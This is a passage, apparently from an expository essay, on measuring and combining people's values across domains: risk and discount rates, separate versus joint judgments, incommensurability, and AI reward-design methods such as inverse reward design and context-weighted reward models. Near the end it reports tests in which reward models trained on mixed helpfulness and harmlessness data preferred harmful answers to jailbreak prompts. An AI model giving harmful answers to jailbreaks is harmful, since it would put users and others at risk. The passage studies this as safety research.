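Discount rates raise the same issues. A person who values $100 now as much as $110 in a year has a discount rate of 10%. If she also values 10 migraine-free days this year as much as 15 next year, her rate for health appears to be 50%. She might still be more patient than her neighbours in both domains.

In experiments published in 1996, the psychologist Gretchen Chapman found that people's discount rates for health and for money were only weakly related, although their answers within each domain were much more consistent. In 2008, Christopher Chabris, David Laibson and others compared 555 people's discount rates for money with habits such as smoking and exercise. No correlation was above 0.28, but the discount rate predicted these habits at least as well as age, sex or education did. As with risk, people's attitudes to delay are somewhat related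 across domains, but too weakly to justify using a discount rate for money in a decision about health.

The apparent rates can also differ for reasons other than impatience. If the value of migraine-free days grows with the square root of their number, 15 days are only about 22% better than 10, so the person above has a discount rate of 22% for health rather than 50%. People can save or borrow money, which ties their answers about money to market interest rates, but they can't save a healthy week for later. Someone about to retire may also have more use for good health next year.

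### Finding the boundaries from people's choices

In all these studies, the researchers chose the domains. Dillenberger and Lu (2026), in *Pure Risk*, propose a theory in which a person's choices reveal the boundaries between domains. Their example is a traveller who considers a holiday in Rome as good as $3,000, New York as good as $2,950 and Barcelona as good as $2,800. He is risk-neutral over money, so an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 is worth $2,900 to him. Expected utility theory implies that an even chance of Rome or Barcelona must also be worth $2,900 to him, and that he should prefer a guaranteed trip to New York. But he prefers the gamble, because he enjoys uncertainty about cities more than uncertainty about money.

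The traveller's attitude to risk is different for mountain holidays than for city holidays. He values a holiday in the Rockies at $3,000, one in the Alps at $2,800, and an even chance of either at $2,900, just as he would value an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 in cash. Mountain holidays therefore belong to the same domain as money for him, while city holidays belong to another. A researcher would be unlikely to guess this division.

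In the model, each prize x has a value u(x) when it is certain, and each domain i has a function φᵢ that represents the person's attitude to risk there. To evaluate a gamble, the person first finds the certainty equivalent, on the scale of u, of the part of the gamble inside each domain:

cᵢ = φᵢ⁻¹(sum of qᵢ(x) × φᵢ(u(x)))

where qᵢ(x) is the probability of prize x if the prize comes from domain i. He then averages the cᵢ, weighting each by the probability that the prize comes from that domain. The more φᵢ curves downwards, the more cautious he is in that domain.

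Set the value of $2,800 at 0 and that of $3,000 at 1, so that $2,950 has a value of 0.75. Let φ(t) = t for money and mountains, and φ(t) = t⁴ for cities. The gamble between Rome and Barcelona is then worth

(½ × 1⁴ + ½ × 0⁴)^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

which is more than New York's 0.75 and equivalent to about $2,968. If the Alps replace Barcelona, the gamble has only one prize in each domain, so its value is the plain average, 0.5, or $2,900. The replacement lowers the value of the gamble by $68, although he likes the Alps exactly as much as Barcelona.

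This is also how to find a boundary between domains in the theory. The traveller likes a sure trip to Rome and a sure trip to the Rockies equally, but prefers an even chance of Rome or Barcelona to an even chance of the Rockies or Barcelona. Rome and the Rockies must therefore belong to different domains. Dillenberger and Lu call two prizes *related* if, whenever a person finds two gambles over these prizes and any third prize equally good, the gambles remain equally good after both are mixed with more of the third prize. They prove that, apart from some exceptional cases, prizes are related exactly when they belong to the same domain.

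Under this result, if the outcomes of health insurance and those of an investment are related, an analyst may use risk aversion estimated from one to predict choices about the other. Otherwise the analyst has to measure risk aversion again. The analyst also needs to know how much people value the new outcomes when they are certain, because a shared φ does not determine u.

Dillenberger and Lu's work is theoretical, but they cite a 2024 study by DeJarnette in which people were considerably more cautious with Amazon credit than with goods of the same monetary value. They also cite a holiday experiment by Toussaert that is harder to fit into their model. Some people preferred one destination to another but liked an even chance of either more than the certainty of their favourite, perhaps because they enjoyed the surprise. Within a domain, the basic model rules this out because the value of a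 gamble must lie between the values of its best and worst prizes.

The city could try a version of the test with a resident who considers 12 fewer injuries exactly as good as 48 more hectares of wetland. An interviewer asks her to compare two coin tosses. One brings either the 12 fewer injuries or no change, and the other brings either the 48 hectares or no change. If she prefers one toss, the two improvements belong to different domains of risk for her, and the city shouldn't use her caution about wetland to predict her caution about roads. If she is indifferent, they may still belong to different domains, because she might prefer one gamble at a different probability or with a different outcome in place of no change.

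## Which answer should count when separate and joint judgments disagree?

Suppose a resident fills in one questionnaire about the wetland scheme and, a month later, another about the road scheme. Later she fills in a third, which presents both schemes on one page. Each time she says how much extra tax she would pay per year.

| | Asked separately | Asked on one page |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland scheme only | $60 | $40 |
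| Road scheme only | $40 | $70 |
| Both schemes | not asked | $90 |

The schemes and the facts she has about them are the same throughout. If the city can afford only one, her separate answers favour the wetland and her joint answers favour the roads. A smaller oddity is that, in the right-hand column, the schemes are worth $110 one at a time but only $90 as a pair.

### Trusting the wider view

The simplest policy is to use the answers a person gives in joint judgment, when she can see more of the alternatives. Sunstein and colleagues believe that most people prefer a "wide view screen" to a narrow one and have more confidence in the decisions they make with it. They regard the shift from separate to joint judgment in their punitive damages experiment as an improvement in people's judgment.

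They find similar patterns in government spending. In one study they cite, which covered five hundred ways of saving lives, the median cost of saving a year of life was $23,000 for the American aviation regulator, $88,000 for the workplace safety regulator and several million dollars for the environmental regulator. Spending the same money differently could apparently have saved 60,000 more lives a year. Each agency's decisions may have looked reasonable until somebody compared them in one table. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objects that such tables can mislead, since people may have good reason to spend more on risks they did not choose and cannot control.

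The case for the wider view is strongest when separate choices leave people worse off by their own standards, as when narrow bracketers pick a dominated pair of gambles. The resident's separate answers don't have this flaw, because choosing the wetland doesn't leave her with less of everything. We therefore need some other reason to think her joint answers are better.

Seeing two options together can also change what people pay attention to without giving them any information they need. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment about a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave them $500 each. When people saw both, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal one the higher rating. The comparison makes the extra $100 obvious, while seeing the unequal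 settlement alone draws attention to the neighbour's larger share. The separate rating might be a better guide to how someone who accepts the $600 will feel, because she will go on living next door to the neighbour and may soon forget the $500 offer.

Someone who accepts the broad view should present the schemes together and treat the separate answers as provisional. This leaves open how much else to present with them.

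### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced this problem in 1954, when he set out what became the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. Mamou (2018) notes in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that Savage required a description of the possible states of the world to include everything relevant. Taken literally, this would give each person a single enormous decision about how to live. In practice, people work with a simplified problem, which Savage called a *small world*.

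Savage explained the difference between small and large worlds with two proverbs, which *Making decisions in large worlds* quotes. "Look before you leap" is good advice in a small world, where it is always feasible to look. In a large world, you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

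An outcome in a small world is a gamble in the larger one. The outcome "340 hectares", for example, comes with an unspecified number of injuries, an unspecified level of tax and everything else the questionnaire leaves out. The small-world problem is sound only if the probabilities and values that fit a person's choices in it agree with those she would use in the larger problem.

She can't check this from inside the small problem. Suppose the resident thinks that the next decade is equally likely to be dry or wet. A restored hectare would be worth twice as much to her in a dry decade, because the ponds on nearby farms would dry up, but the questionnaire doesn't mention ponds. One scheme would provide 40 hectares if the decade is dry and none if it is wet. Another would provide 60 hectares if it is wet and none if it is dry. Counting a hectare as 1 in a wet decade and 2 in a dry one, she works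 out

dry-decade scheme: 0.5 × 40 × 2 = 40
wet-decade scheme: 0.5 × 60 × 1 = 30

and chooses the first. An analyst who assumes that a hectare is always worth the same will conclude that she expects a dry decade with a probability of two thirds, since ⅔ × 40 is greater than ⅓ × 60 in the same proportion. Every choice she makes between schemes of this kind will fit that probability perfectly. Her answers depend only on probability multiplied by value, so no further question about hectares and weather could expose the mistake. It would do damage when the city used the two-thirds figure elsewhere, for instance to judge a road scheme that helps only in wet decades.

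Savage thought that people would seldom be misled by such cases, but he admitted that he had no workable test for them. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) argues that his axioms justify maximising expected utility when a person has modelled all the uncertainties, but not, in general, inside a small world. People also cannot always list what they have left out. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* treats unforeseen contingencies as a separate kind of uncertainty, which Savage's theory cannot accommodate. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which a person whose awareness grows over time can still rely on a limited model of the world.

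This weakens the broad view as well as the narrow one. The page with two schemes is also a small world, because it leaves out schools and hospitals. It is an improvement if it brings in something that interacts with wetland, but otherwise it may only distract. An elicitor who takes Savage seriously would therefore look for the few outside facts most likely to change the value of a hectare, such as the ponds, and vary those.

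### Values made up during the interview

Perhaps the resident did not hold the values in either column of the table before anyone asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic is the best-known defender of the view that people often construct their preferences while answering. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with gambles. In those he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, many people chose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher selling price on the second. If choosing and pricing produce opposite orders, it is hard to say which order the person already had.

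Sunstein and colleagues take this seriously enough to list it as the most basic objection to their own ideal, a legal system whose penalties make sense when viewed as a whole. If people construct moral judgments "on the fly", there may be no coherent set of intuitions for the system to reflect. They raise other objections too:

- People may agree about which fraud is worse than which other fraud, and still disagree about how frauds rank against injuries. Justice Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission that wrote the federal sentencing guidelines, said that it had not rationalised the whole system because it couldn't. He invited doubters to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and compare lists with their friends.
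- Popular intuitions may be the wrong standard. Most people want punishment to fit the wrong, while many economists want it to deter, which means punishing more heavily when offenders are hard to catch.
- Ranking every kind of misconduct against every other is too complicated a task for ordinary people, and critics could accuse any questionnaire that attempted it of bias.

Whoever picks the comparison can also steer the result. The deaths of some buffalo seem minor next to human deaths but serious next to damaged plants. In the resident's case, a parks department could ask for a joint judgment of wetland and new street furniture, while a transport department could ask for one of wetland and injured children. Showing her every possible comparison would avoid the bias but overwhelm her.

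Penalties could be perfectly coherent and still all be three times too high. Sunstein and colleagues still call incoherence unacceptable once people have noticed it, but they recommend correcting the worst anomalies instead of seeking complete coherence. As one model, they discuss a Texas Parks and Wildlife Department schedule that scores each species from 0 to 3 on eight criteria, including scarcity and ecological role, and converts the adjusted total into dollars. The schedule values a loggerhead turtle at $1,050.50 and an elk at $1. They concede that this looks a bit arbitrary, but anyone can see the criteria and challenge them.

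Constructed answers can still be useful. In the experiment by Hsee and colleagues, the students who compared two programmers presumably valued experience before they saw the second candidate. Similarly, the resident may have firmly believed all along that injuries matter more than wetland, without having a firm idea of how many dollars either is worth.

Slovic and others have compared the elicitor to an architect, who helps to build something, rather than an archaeologist, who digs up what is already there. On this view, the interviewer should show the resident both columns, explain how they conflict and let her work out an answer she can defend. Repeating the exercise with different comparisons would also be wise. If she values wetland at $40 when judging it beside road injuries and $65 beside playgrounds, the report to the city should include both figures and the comparison that produced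 each.

### Goods that change each other's value

The $20 gap in the right-hand column may not need correcting. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes *organic unities*. His main example was the awareness of a beautiful object. Moore thought that the object had little value if nobody perceived it, and that mere awareness also had little value, but that enjoying the object's beauty was very valuable. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives more everyday cases, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

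Under Moore's principle, we can't add the two schemes' separate values of $40 and $70 and conclude that together they are worth $110. Nor can we infer from a whole's excellence that any of its parts is excellent. Moore thought that a part keeps its own value when it joins a whole, and he attributed any difference between the whole's value and the sum of its parts' values to the combination. He recommended judging things by imagining each of them existing alone. An elicitor who follows him would ask about each scheme alone, then about the pair, and record an interaction of −$20.

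Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) attacked a different inference that moral philosophers often draw from pairs of examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains his target with two cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, and Rachels concluded from this that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

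Rachels's argument assumes that a factor which matters anywhere must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Kagan traces this to a further assumption, that an act's moral status is the *sum* of separate contributions from each factor. He asks why the factors should be added and not, say, multiplied. If one factor multiplies another, it can be very important in general and still make no difference when the other is zero. There are also pairs of cases in which killing seems much worse than letting die, so if Rachels's reasoning were sound, we could use it to prove both that killing is worse and that it isn't.

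A survey interviewer can commit the same fallacy. Suppose the interviewer describes a wetland closed to the public, finds that residents don't care whether it has footpaths, and concludes that footpaths are worth nothing. The interviewer has learned only how residents value footpaths in a wetland they can't enter. A holist would ask the question again about a wetland that is open to the public.

But holism does not explain why the resident's order reversed. Both wetland figures, $60 and $40, are for getting the wetland scheme *without* the road scheme. Moore and Kagan describe how goods affect each other when a person gets both, or how features of an act combine. They give no reason why a good should be worth less because another good appears on the same page. A holist can therefore accept the −$20 and still say that at least one column is wrong.

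### Moving the interaction into the description

Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, defends separability against many apparent counterexamples. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, and giving it to either would be equally good. If the value of a gamble depends only on how good each possible result is, tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to the first patient. Yet many people think the coin is fairer. This looks like an interaction between the two possible results, because the second patient's chance seems to matter even if she loses.

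Broome answers that "the second patient goes without" is an incomplete description. A patient who goes without after a fair chance is better off than one who never had a chance, because unfairness itself harms the person who suffers it. Once the description of each result includes any such harm, the coin toss has better possible results, and we can still judge each one separately.

This defence can work too well. An analyst could make the resident's joint answers additive by listing a third attribute, "both schemes go ahead", worth −$20:

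40 + 70 − 20 = 90

The same trick would work for any three numbers, and Brown proves a general version. It applies even to what seems to be a clear case of interaction, the view Brown attributes to Kant that happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. We can treat each outcome as a bundle of three facts, one for each of the other three outcomes, stating that it did not happen. We can then find values for these facts that add up to the value of each outcome.

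| Outcome | Value of the outcome | Value of the fact that it did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 4 |

For example, the value of being virtuous and happy is the sum of the last three numbers in the right-hand column, 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. If we can choose the parts freely like this, additivity is compatible with any view about whole outcomes.

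If people may treat an option as different whenever the alternative to it changes, no pattern of preferences is inconsistent. Mamou calls this the "emptiness problem". Broome illustrates it with Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice can defend these preferences as consistent by saying that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, so it is a different option from staying at home when the alternative is Rome. Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Alternatively, we can let Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between those that do not differ in such a way.

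Either rule gives a sensible result for the resident. Getting the wetland when the city is also fixing the roads may differ from getting it alone, if she then has less money left or less need of a public success. That difference could justify the −$20. But getting the wetland is the same outcome whether or not the page she read beforehand mentions roads, so the rule would not justify the reversal.

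Applying the rule, though, requires someone to decide which differences it is rational to care about. This suits Broome, whose book concerns what is good for people and not simply what they prefer, but it is awkward for a city that wants to follow its residents' values without judging them. The philosopher James Dreier would ask Maurice himself whether he cares how each option relates to the alternative he would be turning down. Mamou objects that the supporting preferences Dreier looks for may concern choices that could never arise, such as one between mountaineering and "staying at home when Rome was the alternative", and may be absent when the original preferences seem quite reasonable. Dreier's question is still easy for an interviewer to ask. A resident who says "I just hadn't thought about the roads" has given a very different answer from one who says "we shouldn't spend on birds while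 children are being hurt".

Brown suggests another limit on redescription. Additivity has real content when the parts can exist by themselves, as the halves of a painting can. Each half might be dull while the contrast between them makes the whole exciting. The city can build either scheme without the other, so it makes sense to ask what each is worth alone. But the attribute "both schemes go ahead" can't exist without the schemes. An analyst who follows Broome may add such an attribute if there is a reason for it, but can learn its value only by asking about the two schemes together. Redescription therefore simplifies the formula without removing the need for questions that span both domains.

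### When neither option is better

The resident might also say that she can't compare injuries with wetland. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Under his test, if two options are equally good, any small improvement to one makes it better than the other. To apply it, the interviewer could offer 42 hectares of wetland instead of 40. If the resident clearly prefers 42 hectares to 40 but still finds neither scheme better, she didn't consider the original schemes equally good.

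A range of weights can represent such a gap. In the earlier example, where the road scheme scored 0.4 and the wetland scheme 0.5, every weight for injuries from 0.5 to 0.6 might fit the resident's values equally well.

| Weight for injuries | Road scheme | Wetland scheme, 40 hectares | Wetland scheme, 42 hectares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The larger wetland scheme beats the smaller one at every weight in the range, but whether either beats the road scheme depends on the weight. In the earlier discussion of regret, a range like this represented what the analyst hadn't yet found out, and another question could narrow it. If Raz is right, there may be no more precise weight to find, and a questionnaire that forces an answer will produce a meaningless number.

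Sometimes neither of two colours seems redder than the other, though they don't seem equally red. Broome (2021), in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, argues that this is because "redder" is vague. "Better" would then be vague in the same way. Sunstein and colleagues take no position on whether values are incommensurable, but they suspect that the *experience* of being unable to compare comes partly from category-bound thinking. This kind of difficulty might fade with practice or better information.

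Incommensurability could explain why the resident ranked the schemes differently on different days, since she would have made no mistake in picking either, but some of the disagreement between separate and joint judgments must have another cause. If people were picking at random, showing the schemes together should not shift a large group's answers in any particular direction. In the experiments with health and environmental causes, showing the two together consistently raised support for health.

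An elicitor who accepts incommensurability should allow "I can't say" as an answer, then offer more information and a small improvement to one option, and record a gap if the resident still can't decide. The city then has an incomplete ranking and must choose by some other means, such as a vote. It also needs to keep track of what it has already chosen, because the ranking permits a series of exchanges that leaves it worse off. It could exchange a 42-hectare plan for the road scheme, and later exchange the road scheme for a 40-hectare plan, ending up with two hectares fewer than it started with.

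## How do AI methods combine rewards specified for separate settings?

An engineer who writes a reward function usually tests it in a few settings and adjusts the numbers until the robot behaves well in all of them. Those numbers may not reflect what the engineer wants in other settings. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She considers only lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that maximizes this function as written may later drive into lava.

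### A written reward as evidence

Their solution is for the robot to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, given the setting she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour she really values in that setting:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

M is the setting, w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote, and w is the list that expresses what she really wants. φ̃ gives the average amount of each feature, such as metres of grass, that the robot encounters when it follows w̃ in M, so w·φ̃ is the true value of its behaviour. β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. When β is zero, the robot learns nothing about w from the weights she wrote.

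Bayes' rule then gives the robot's updated beliefs:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by it keeps a list of weights from being judged more probable merely because it gives all behaviour a high reward.

Alice's setting contains no lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), and the robot learns nothing about that weight. It therefore considers many plausible lists of weights and chooses a route that does well under the worst of them. In simulations, this reliably kept the robot out of the lava when it had a direct indicator of terrain type. The robot did less well when Alice's reward relied on a program that first sorted the terrain into the types she knew about. It considered only rewards that were linear in its raw sensor readings, and the sorting was not,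 so it had to find weights that matched the behaviour her reward produced as well as work out how uncertain to be about them.

Planning for the worst makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. It can also make the robot's choices depend on the arbitrary zero of each feature's scale, so the designers have to pick a reference point for comparing rewards.

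### One reward for each setting

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, extended the idea to several settings. The designer writes a separate reward for each, and the robot treats them as independent pieces of evidence about a single list of true weights:

P(w | all the written rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 1 for each metre of path and *g* for each metre of lawn. In the first garden, it can cross 10 metres of lawn or go round by 20 metres of path. In the second, the lawn is also 10 metres across, but the way round is 40 metres. The designer writes *g* = 5 for the first garden, which makes the robot go round, and *g* = 3 for the second, which makes it cross. The two values contradict each other if we read them literally, but they are compatible as evidence,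 because the first suggests that *g* is above 2 and the second that it is below 4.

To illustrate the update, suppose the true *g* is 1, 3 or 5 with equal probability, β is 0.1, and the designer chooses between two rewards, one for each route. If *g* is 3, the true reward is −20 for going round the first garden and −30 for crossing it, so the designer chooses the reward that sends the robot round with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻³) = 0.73.

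| True *g* | Probability of "go round" in garden 1 | Probability of "cross" in garden 2 | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The average is 3, and Ratner and colleagues have the robot plan with the average weights. In realistic problems, Z is too hard to calculate exactly, so they estimate it from random samples.

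The researchers tested the method on people recruited online, who moved sliders to set the weights until a robot followed a path they had been shown. In one study, 30 people did this for five maps with different types of terrain. In another, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Everyone designed rewards both ways, one per environment and a single one for all of them. On average, designing them separately took 51.4% less time. It also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the gap between the true reward the robot earned and the best it could have earned. Separate design still did better when the researchers applied the same Bayesian inference to the single rewards, so the inference alone doesn't explain the whole gain.

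The advantage was smaller in follow-up studies with a wider range of maps (25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret). It was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the task was easy with either method, and with all five, people had to think about every weight at once even when they worked on one map at a time.

Ratner and colleagues' method assumes that the same weights on shared features apply in every environment. This assumption is stronger than the independence conditions for outcomes known with certainty, because each feature must contribute both separately and at a constant rate. Ratner and colleagues could not test it, because a single hidden reward generated all the paths that participants tried to match.

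The gardens show what can go wrong without it. Suppose the owner cares a lot about the first lawn, where *g* is 5, and little about the second, where *g* is 1. The designer could write the same two rewards, and the robot would again settle on 3. If the way round the first garden later grew to 40 metres, the robot would cross the lawn at an apparent cost of 30, but the true cost to the owner would be 50. An engineer could fix this by making "first lawn" a separate feature, but nothing in the two rewards indicates that this is needed.

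### When the rewards conflict

Rewards can also conflict because one of them is wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. One learning method confidently infers that she prefers toast, and another that she prefers cake. Multiplying the two methods' probabilities then makes every set of reward weights very unlikely, and the most probable set may be meaningless.

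A common alternative is to add the rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example in which a robot must move permanently to one of three states. The two rewards are [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0], each of which puts weight on a different one of three features. The feature values below are invented to fit their description.

| State | Features | First reward | Second reward | Sum |
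|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s₃ | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s₄ | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The robot goes to s₂ under the first reward alone and to s₃ under the second alone. Both states have the third feature. Under the sum of the two rewards, the robot goes to s₄, which doesn't have that feature.

Say the third feature is an unbroken vase. If the owner doesn't care about the vase, s₄ is a good compromise. But perhaps she does care, and the designers left it out of their rewards because the robot never broke it in their tests. Each reward would then work well in its own setting, but a robot maximizing their sum would break a vase that both designers wanted to keep.

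Their remedy, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, combines the behaviours that the rewards produce instead of the rewards themselves. The program picks a random share *b* and simulates a set of runs in which that share follows the first reward and the rest follow the second. It then infers which weights would lead a robot to behave like this mixture, and repeats this with other values of *b*. In the example, every run ends with the vase intact, so the inferred weights will reward keeping it intact. Weights of [1, 1, 2], for instance, give s₂ and s₃ a score of 3 and s₄ only 1.6. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that a robot following any of the inferred rewards does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would under the worse of the two original rewards.

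This safety rules out some sensible compromises. In another of their examples, an assistant chooses among flights that cost $1 and take nine hours, $2 and five hours, $6 and two hours, or $9 and one hour. One reward weights an hour nine times as heavily as a dollar, which favours the fastest flight. The other does the reverse, which favours the cheapest. Adding the two rewards would favour the $2 flight, which may well be what the traveller wants. But the remedy mixes the two behaviours instead, so it can only lead to the fastest or the cheapest flight.

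A variant of the method allows each weight to come from either source, so it can recommend the $2 flight. However, it no longer guarantees that the robot will preserve what the two behaviours have in common, and if the sources disagree on *n* weights, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Both versions must solve a separate inference problem for every sample, which the researchers warn could require a prohibitive amount of computation in realistic environments. They tested both versions only in a small simulated kitchen.

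Adding rewards can fail even when both are correct. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that values work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value for each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth. The total value is 3.00 for always working, 1.00 for always playing, and 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow on, so the agent plays today. But it repeats the calculation every day and gets the same answer, so it always plays, which is the worst of the three plans.

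Pitis builds on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each objective and the overall preference satisfy expected utility theory, and the agent is indifferent between any two options that are equally good on every objective, then the overall value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with the same weights in every situation. Pitis proves that such an agent can't also stick to its plans if the objectives discount the future at different rates and its reward depends only on the current state and action. The reward must also depend on the past, for example by making play worth less to an agent that has already played. The agent can track the relevant history with one extra number per objective.

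### Asking for the weights

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start from a person's objectives instead of combining finished rewards. The designer keeps asking why each objective matters until reaching the fundamental ones. Avoiding tolls, for example, matters because it saves money. The designer then chooses a measurable outcome variable for each fundamental objective, such as the cost of a trip in dollars, and uses a diagram of causes and effects to remove redundant variables. The person then answers questions about imaginary outcomes, and a program fits one weight to each remaining variable.

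Every answer rules out some weights. If a traveller would rather arrive ten minutes earlier than save $4, ten times her weight on a minute must be at least four times her weight on a dollar. The program picks each question to cut through the middle of the remaining possible weights, so the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables and only slowly with the precision required. The paper gives algorithms and proofs but no experiments.

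Shi and Knox assume that the reward is linear. They argue that this makes the calculation feasible and the weights easy to interpret, and that designers can build any non-linear effects into the variables. Designers can build in interactions this way only if they already know about them.

They also present it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict, but this means the method can't detect a violation of its own assumption. Some weights remain possible whichever way a person answers each question, so even answers chosen by tossing a coin would be consistent. The answers of a traveller who pays more to save time on business trips than on holidays would be consistent too. A designer could check for this by asking the same question about minutes and dollars once for each kind of trip.

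### Averaging over situations that nobody recorded

Reward models trained on people's comparisons face a similar problem if the data don't record the situation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the model's input, such as who made the comparison or by what criterion. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option wins a comparison against another.

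The Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. In an example from the paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and some of the feedback concerns Pell Grants for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth 10 units of utility to each of the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 unit to each of the others, whose time it wastes. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should provide it. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, and the reward model learns to rank it lower. The same thing can happen with one person in two situations, if the rarer situation matters much more.

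Comparisons affected by hidden context still give the correct ranking by average utility if that context adds the same kind of random variation to every option independently. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method is guaranteed to recover this ranking from such comparisons, however many there are.

They then examined a public dataset from Anthropic in which people judged half the pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data, without indicating which criterion applied to each pair. The tests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

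| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

As a partial remedy, they trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that some hidden context matters. When one of these models scored each answer by the bottom of its range, it preferred the harmful answer for only 13.4% of jailbreak prompts and still preferred the more helpful answer for 66.2% of ordinary prompts. This safeguard is useful, but it assumes that the lower score should count, and it doesn't measure how much helpfulness people would give up for safety.

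### Weights that depend on the context

If the context is available, a model can use it to set the weights. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced a reward model called ArmoRM that does this. It gives each answer 19 scores for different objectives, and a second network, called a *gate*, turns the prompt into 19 weights that sum to one. Apart from a correction for bias, the overall reward is

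R(x, y) = g₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, the r's are the scores and the g's are the weights.

With just two objectives, answer A might score 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, while answer B scores 0.4 and 0.6. If a prompt about a recipe gets weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, A has the higher weighted total, 0.76 to 0.44. If a prompt about the dose of a medicine gets the reverse weights, B has the higher total, 0.56 to 0.34.

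ArmoRM therefore assumes additivity across objectives for any one prompt, but lets the weights on them change from prompt to prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for examining reward models, warns that for this reason no single set of weights can represent ArmoRM. The gate improved ArmoRM's performance on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer. This shows that varying the weights helps to predict judgments, but not that people would give the same weights for a particular prompt if asked.

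*PrefMoE* (2026) describes a robot reward model whose gate depends on the robot's course of action, so two courses of action may get different weights even when the model is comparing them with each other. In ArmoRM, both answers to a prompt get the same weights. PrefMoE's design can represent interactions among the features of an option, but a designer can no longer read off a fixed trade-off, even for one situation.

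The context can also be the person judging. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a model of how people from different cultures would share out humanitarian aid. The model has eight sets of weights over seven ethical criteria, and a gate blends them according to what is known about the participant. Nowak tested it on 98 million simulated choices whose underlying values were fixed in advance. It recovered the overall ranking of the criteria perfectly but was less successful at sorting the simulated people into their hidden groups, scoring 0.671 where 1 is perfect. Nobody has yet trained it on real answers, so we don't know whether people's values have this structure.

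### Merging specialist judges

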